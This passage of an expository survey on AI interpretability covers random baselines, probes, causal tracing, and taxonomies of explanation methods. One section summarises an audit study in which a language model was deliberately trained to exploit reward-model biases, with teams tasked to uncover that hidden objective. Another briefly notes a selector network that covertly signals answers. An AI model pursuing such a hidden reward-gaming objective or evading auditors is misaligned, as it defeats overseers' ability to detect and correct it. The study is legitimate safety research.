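The partly random versions were still of some use because the rest of each autoencoder learned from the data. But if the learned directions were the network's own features, replacing them with nearly random ones should have worsened the results much more.

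The same paper also reports a test in which the true features were known. The researchers mixed 3,200 artificial features, some much more common than others, into vectors of 100 numbers and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, at least if real activations resemble these mixtures.

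### A statistical version of the test

Méloux and colleagues turn such comparisons into a general statistical test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions because a standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

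The proposed test works for any method that yields a score. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B randomised versions of it, and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

A small p means that randomised networks rarely do as well. With 20 randomised versions, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a test this small can meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

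Méloux's group applied this test to probes, using 100 randomised versions of each model. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish the trained BERT from the randomised ones at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. In the small language model Pythia-160M, a probe on the initial word vectors explained about 45% of the variation in the locations of places. Random layers applied to the same vectors lowered this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those random layers.

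BERT's layers could still contain information about sentiment despite these results. Even a randomised network gives different words different activations, and a probe can presumably learn from those activations which words appear in positive reviews. The trained network's advantage over the randomised one measures what training contributed, which a comparison with guessing can't show.

Researchers can randomise several other things, and each choice tests a different claim. *Explaining Explainability* (2024), a study of concept activation vectors, describes the usual baseline for TCAV, which makes a vector from two random sets of pictures.

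| What is random | What a similar score would mean |
|---|---|
| The network's weights | The result doesn't depend on what the network learned |
| The network's training labels | The result doesn't depend on the link between inputs and labels |
| The probe's labels, as in control tasks | The probe can learn the task by itself |
| The pictures used to make a concept vector | An arbitrary direction would do as well as the concept |
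| Part of a sparse autoencoder | The score doesn't depend on the learned features |

### When two results answer the same question

Comparison with a random baseline can rule out an explanation, but it can't show which of two explanations is better if both beat the baseline. Méloux and colleagues argue that choosing between such explanations is the deeper problem, and that researchers should state three things before testing: which questions the explanation must answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they will measure errors. Probe accuracy and circuit faithfulness can both be described in these terms, but they differ on all three. Two scores can be ranked against each other only if the questions and the measure of error are the same.

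Their smallest example is a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two hidden units and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. One researcher explains the output by the left copy alone, another by the right copy alone, and a third by both. On ordinary inputs, all three explanations predict every output. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two single-copy explanations are equally simple. But if the input is 0 and someone sets the left copy to 1, the network outputs 1, while the right-copy explanation predicts 0. Setting the right copy to 1 instead refutes the left-copy explanation. The explanation that uses both copies predicts the output correctly in both cases.

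Adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that survive, so a test with interventions is at least as strict as the same test without them. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. Researchers can still choose questions that favour their own explanation, but the scheme requires them to disclose the choice. Méloux's group exempt exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses, and studies of whether people find an explanation usable.

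Barez and colleagues likewise propose a unified framework for evaluating claims about a network's internal mechanisms, but they still list evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers studying how language models store facts have sometimes taken an answer to one question for an answer to another. Causal tracing is a method for finding the layers that matter when a model completes a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The researcher adds noise to the words for the subject so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations at one layer. If the answer returns, that layer carried important information. The strongest effects were often in the middle layers, and researchers used this to justify changing facts by editing the weights there.

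In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a fact to a layer shows that the fact should be edited there. For each fact, they compared the strength of the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit to that layer, and found almost no relationship. The choice of layer predicted edit success well, but the tracing results added very little to that prediction. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found no sign of the fact.

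Both methods worked, but they measure different things. Tracing tests where restoring an activation brings back the answer, while editing tests where changing the weights replaces it. Information passes through many layers on its way to the output, and a change at any of several points can alter the result, so finding where to edit requires testing edits. Méloux and colleagues similarly say that restoring an activation has a well-defined effect, but that this does not establish that the mechanism is located there.

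### Audits with a planted objective

Methods from different classes can be compared directly if they are used for the same practical task. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, including by exploiting their supposed biases. They then asked four teams, who were not told the objective, to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find it.

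The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, experiments on the model's behaviour and searches through the training data. This makes the audit a realistic test, because an investigator would use everything available, but it also makes it hard to tell how much each tool contributed. A team that finds the objective in the training data has not explained the network. With only four teams, differences in skill could have affected the results as much as differences in access.

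Fraser-Taliente's group later compared AI agents given a natural language autoencoder with agents given a sparse autoencoder. This comparison isolated the tools better than the earlier one, so the difference in success was easier to attribute to the tools.

An audit measures whether a method helps someone find a particular kind of problem. Audits are therefore a good basis for choosing investigation tools, but not for deciding whether a tool's individual statements are true, because a false description can happen to send the investigator in the right direction and a true one can be about something else. Objectives that researchers deliberately train into a model may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

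### Claims about networks A and B

Each claim about the two small networks can be given a test that could refute it. In the last row, "because" means the alarm would otherwise have stayed silent.

| Kind | Claim | Question | Test | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing (proxy) | 0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 is within 0.25 of both networks | How close is the formula to the outputs? | Compare them on the four on-off inputs | A larger error on any of the four |
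| Processing (occlusion) | At (1,1), neither sensor is needed by itself | Would the output change if one sensor were off? | Switch off each sensor in turn | An output other than 1 |
| Representation | A's hidden layer records whether both sensors are on, and B's does not | Can anyone tell from the hidden values? | Compare the hidden values for all four inputs | A has the same values at (1,1) as at another input, or B has different values at (1,1) and (1,0) |
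| Processing through representations | At (1,1), A's second unit lowers the output by 1 | What does this unit contribute? | Set the unit to 0 | An output other than 2 |
| Processing through representations | At (1,1), B's first unit supplies the whole output | What does this unit contribute? | Set the unit to 0 | An output above 0 |
| Written explanation | With both sensors on, the alarm rang because sensor 1 fired | Would it have rung without sensor 1? | Switch off sensor 1 | The alarm keeps ringing |

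Only the written explanation fails, and it fails for both networks. At (1,1), B doesn't need sensor 1, yet its first unit, which copies sensor 1, supplies the whole output. These two claims are compatible because the tests change different things. Switching off sensor 1 also activates B's second unit, whereas setting the first unit to 0 leaves the second at 0.

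## Objections to the three classes and rival classifications

Circuit tracing fits two of the 2018 survey's classes, so the claims about networks A and B needed an extra heading, "processing through representations". Some of this difficulty in classifying comes from newer methods, but some was already present in the survey.

### Inconsistencies in the 2018 survey

One explanation can fall into two classes, because the first two classes depend on what an explanation is about, while the third depends on how the network was made. Gilpin and colleagues allow for this overlap when they describe the third class. Suppose an engineer builds a network by hand and reserves one hidden unit for "both sensors are on". The network is then a self-explaining architecture. If training had produced the same weights and a researcher had found the unit with a probe, the same statement about the unit would be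 a representation explanation.

The survey places a training method by Ross and colleagues under attention networks, in the third class. The method adjusts how sensitive a network's output is to its input, so that the network is "right for the right reasons". But gradient salience maps measure this sensitivity, and salience maps belong to the first class.

A more serious problem is that the survey defines processing explanations in two ways. It first compares them to a program's execution trace, but later describes them as emulating the processing and as "admittedly non-representative of the underlying decision processes". These definitions differ because a single formula can emulate both network A and network B even though their traces differ. LIME fits only the later definition, while circuit tracing aims at the earlier one. A reader told that a method "explains processing" therefore can't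 tell whether it is meant to show the network's steps or only to reproduce its outputs. The later definition also includes justifying outputs to build trust. This describes the sentences from Hendricks and colleagues' bird classifier rather well, yet the survey puts them in the third class.

The survey's table of methods has smaller faults besides the stray entry for human evaluation. It lists decision trees alongside proxy models, although the text describes them as a type of proxy model, and it omits generated explanations, which the text discusses at length. An editor could fix both faults without changing the classes.

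### Faults in ten other taxonomies

Classifications other than the 2018 survey's have similar problems. Søgaard (2021) examined ten of them in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* and found every one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent.

Carvalho and colleagues (2019) use two criteria with different names that make the same distinction, between explanations built into the model and explanations made afterwards. Atanasova and colleagues (2020) divide methods into those that use gradients, perturbation and simplification, but attention rollout fits none of these categories. Kotonya and Toni (2020) have one category for explanations that use attention and others for rules and summaries. The first is based on a part of the model and the others on a form of output, so a method that derives rules from attention weights belongs to two categories.

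The taxonomies also disagree with one another on four of the six methods that appear in more than one of them. Most classify LIME as local, for example, but one classifies it as both local and global. Six methods are a small sample, and some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of the same word. Even so, a label isn't much use if readers have to look up whose definition it follows. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, reviewed eleven papers and similarly concluded that researchers often present their categories as mutually exclusive when a method could belong to several.

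Søgaard also objects to the distinction between intrinsic explanations, which a model produces as part of its own operation, and post-hoc ones, which researchers derive afterwards. "Afterwards" means after the prediction when a method explains a single prediction, but after training when a method fits something to many examples. The boundary is also a matter of degree. If researchers train a probe together with the network during its last pass through the training data, it isn't clear whether the probe is intrinsic or post-hoc.

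The double meaning of "post-hoc" is easy to fix by using the term only to mean "after training." The blurred boundary is harder to fix because some methods now fall on it. RECAP, for instance, trains a network so that a separate probe can read it.

### Local or global, forward or backward

Søgaard's replacement sorts methods by the operations they perform. A method may run the network forward on inputs, pass quantities such as gradients back through it, or fit new parameters by minimising an error over a sample. Methods that fit parameters are called global, and the rest are local. Likewise, methods that pass quantities back through the network are called backward, and the rest are forward.

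| | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Attention weights, attention rollout | Gradients, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Global | Probes, clustering of activations | Methods that use training signals to change or extend the network's weights |

These definitions are clearer than "intrinsic" and "post-hoc", but Søgaard doesn't always follow them. Søgaard lists LIME as a local method although it fits a linear model. The reason may be that Søgaard also says global methods typically need a representative sample of data, whereas LIME makes its own sample around one input. The two criteria usually lead to the same classification, but for LIME they lead to opposite ones. Søgaard also lists concept activation vectors as a forward method. Finding the vector takes only forward passes, but calculating a TCAV score takes a gradient.

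One of the general results Søgaard derives from the scheme is that methods in different cells can't be equivalent. Shapley values are a counterexample, if "equivalent" means giving the same scores. One can calculate them by averaging each feature's contribution over every order of adding the features, which requires no fitting and is therefore local. One can also use Lundberg and Lee's weighted regression, which is global by definition. Both procedures give the same scores, so the scheme classifies procedures rather than the explanations they produce.

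### Whether a local method can be unfaithful

Another of these results is that only global methods can be unfaithful. Søgaard considers a method faithful if whatever it fits has zero error. A local method fits nothing and only reads off quantities, so its numbers can't be unfaithful, though people may misinterpret them.

This is partly right. At (1,1), A's gradient is 0 for both sensors, and the mistake would be to conclude that the sensors played no part in the output. But the result depends on a narrow definition of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg ask whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and few people use a salience map only to learn a derivative's value. Guided backpropagation involves no fitting, so it can't be unfaithful by Søgaard's definition, yet its maps hardly change when the network's weights are replaced with random ones.

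LIME is a problem even on Søgaard's own terms, because its proxy can fit badly. The equally weighted linear proxy for A and B was off by 0.25 on all four inputs. If LIME is local, then a local method can be unfaithful. Calling LIME global would preserve Søgaard's result, but "local" would then exclude the best-known method for explaining a single prediction. It seems worth keeping the distinction between an error in a fitted model, which researchers can measure directly, and a false conclusion that someone draws from a correct number.

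### Which charges apply to the 2018 classes

The charge of inconsistency applies fully to the three classes. Their closest parallel among the ten taxonomies is that of Guidotti and colleagues (2018), which distinguishes explaining a whole black-box model, explaining one outcome, inspecting a black box and designing a transparent one. Søgaard objects that a gradient both explains an outcome and inspects a black box. Both classifications mistakenly treat categories that answer different questions as alternatives.

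The 2018 scheme has a single list of classes, and its only repetition concerns decision trees, so redundancy is a less serious problem than incompleteness. The scheme has no obvious place for influence functions, which estimate how much particular training examples affected a model's behaviour and explain neither its processing nor its representations. Barez and colleagues include such methods in their survey but point out that many of them attribute the behaviour entirely to the training data and ignore the internal computation.

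### What the rival schemes sort on

Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) contrasts transparency, where people can understand the model itself, with post-hoc explanation. Lipton also questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. On this view, a simple formula is not automatically transparent. Guidotti and colleagues sort methods by the problem someone wants to solve.

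*Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods mainly by technique. Visualisation highlights the parts of an input that influenced the output, distillation trains a readable model to imitate the network, and intrinsic methods build networks that produce an explanation along with their output. This puts SHAP under distillation and integrated gradients under visualisation. The two techniques differ, but they gave A's sensors the same scores at (1,1), so a user can learn the same thing from different techniques.

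In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen and colleagues sort by what might make an explanation faithful. Supporters of intrinsic models rely on the architecture, while supporters of post-hoc methods believe that a good enough method can explain a model nobody designed for the purpose. The paper adds three newer approaches:

- Developers train the model so that a chosen explanation method becomes faithful.
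- Developers train the model so that faithfulness is easy to measure. A language model can learn to handle texts with missing words, for example, so deleting a word no longer creates an unnatural input. Researchers can then search for the explanation that scores best.
- The model writes its own explanation.

In a known failure of the first approach, one network selects the important words, another predicts from them, and the selector learns to signal the answer through its choice. For example, it might always pick "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The predictor would then be accurate, but "the" would appear to be the reason for a positive prediction. The second approach produces another mixed case for the 2018 scheme, because a map of important words explains processing, but the model was trained so that such maps could be tested.

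Barez and colleagues classify methods by the kind of evidence they provide. Their families range from behavioural tests, through input attribution, concept-based methods and probing, to mechanistic methods, which must examine a model's internals and intervene to establish causes. A method's family can depend on how researchers use it, so a probe becomes mechanistic once they intervene along the direction it found. This is probably the most useful scheme for deciding how far to trust a result, although a method's family guarantees little by itself. For example, patching A and B only with values from (0,1) would count as mechanistic but would not distinguish them.

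Researchers disagree about where mechanistic methods belong. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) gives them a category beside inherent and post-hoc methods, but warns that the categories overlap. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) treats them as one kind of post-hoc method. It also notes that many researchers now call probing mechanistic, although probing is older than the term.

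The table places five methods in each of the main schemes. Some placements follow from a scheme's definitions, not from its published lists.

| Scheme | LIME | Integrated gradients | Linear probe | Attention weights | Sentence a network writes about its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilpin and colleagues | Processing | Processing | Representation | Explanation-producing | Explanation-producing |
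| *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Transparency, in part | Post-hoc |
| Guidotti and colleagues | Explaining an outcome | Explaining an outcome, or inspection | Inspection | Transparent design | Explaining an outcome |
| Søgaard | Local, forward | Local, backward | Global, forward | Local, forward | Local, forward |
| Ras and colleagues | Distillation | Visualisation | No clear place | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
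| Madsen and colleagues | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Intrinsic | Self-explaining |
| Barez and colleagues | Input attribution | Input attribution | Concept-based or probing | Mechanistic, if an intervention confirms them | Behavioural |

The last two columns show a weakness of the 2018 classes. Gilpin et al. and Ras et al. put attention weights in the same category as sentences that a network writes after its answer, although only the attention weights help to compute the output. Madsen et al. separate the two, which is better because they need different tests. Calling attention "intrinsic" is also disputable. Kadem and Zheng class attention maps as post-hoc, presumably because people examine the weights afterwards, even though the mechanism is built in.

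Speith doubts that any single taxonomy can be both complete and useful, and suggests choosing one to suit the purpose. Developers of new methods need to know how existing ones work, while people choosing a method for an application need to know what form its explanations take.

### Comparing models instead of methods

A more radical proposal is to stop concentrating on methods. In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue that computer vision researchers have spent more than a decade building and comparing methods but have hardly asked how interpretable the models are. They think existing tools are good enough to compare what different models represent and compute. It is harder to determine whether the people who rely on a model can understand it, and they say researchers have to measure this. They want independent evaluators for this, rather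 than experts who confirm what they already expect.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) uses tests with human participants to compare how interpretable the features of six vision transformers are. The scores had a common chance level, so the models could be compared directly. Foundation models, which are pretrained on a large scale for many uses, generally had less interpretable features than older supervised models of the same size. Better performance on other tasks did not explain the gap. Features were easier to understand when they responded to a small area of the image and when the model's broad categories resembled people's.

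However, a ranking of models can depend on the method used to produce it. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks to classify chest x-rays and compared their salience maps before and after fine-tuning. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times, so changes in accuracy could not explain changes in the maps. The table shows how much the highlighted regions overlapped, where 1 means identical.

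| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM maps | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ maps |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 does with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 comes last with both, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the difference when they call it a complete reversal. The comparison also covers only one dataset and two methods. But both methods calculate their maps from gradients in the same layers, so even fairly similar methods can lead to different conclusions about which model is best.

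The proposal to compare models still stands, because stable maps and understandable features are different properties. But anyone comparing models has to state their method and their question, so methods still need to be classified.

### The three questions as labels for claims

The 2018 classes work better for labelling claims than for sorting methods. When a method fits two classes, a researcher can label each claim about what it explains separately. This use is close to the classes' original purpose, since Gilpin and colleagues contrast their scheme with Guidotti's by its focus on what each approach can explain rather than how researchers implement it. They also encourage work that combines the categories.

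Three claims about the simplified concept bottleneck for knee x-rays fall into different classes. "The score of 0.9 means the network has detected a bone spur" is a claim about a representation. "The bone spur score added 1.35 to the grade" is a claim about processing. "The image can affect the grade only through the concept scores" is a claim about the architecture. If the bone spur score also carries information about the severity of the arthritis, the first claim is misleading, but the other two are still true. Labelling the whole model "explanation-producing" would hide this difference. Labelling each claim separately also suits circuit tracing and natural language autoencoders, because their output often mixes a description of an internal state with a suggestion about why the model gave its answer.

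*A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) distinguishes what people want explained, who needs the explanation, why they need it and what instrument provides it. Processing and representations are things to be explained, whereas a self-explaining architecture is an instrument. The third label is therefore most informative when it specifies what the design guarantees, as in the claim about the concept scores.

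The processing label also needs dividing, because it covers both how the output depends on the input and the steps in between. "Either sensor is enough to ring the alarm" describes the input-output dependence and is true of both A and B, while "the second hidden unit subtracts 1" describes a step in between and is true only of A. None of these labels indicates how good the evidence is, so it would help to record that too, for example as "a representation claim, from a probe, with no intervention".
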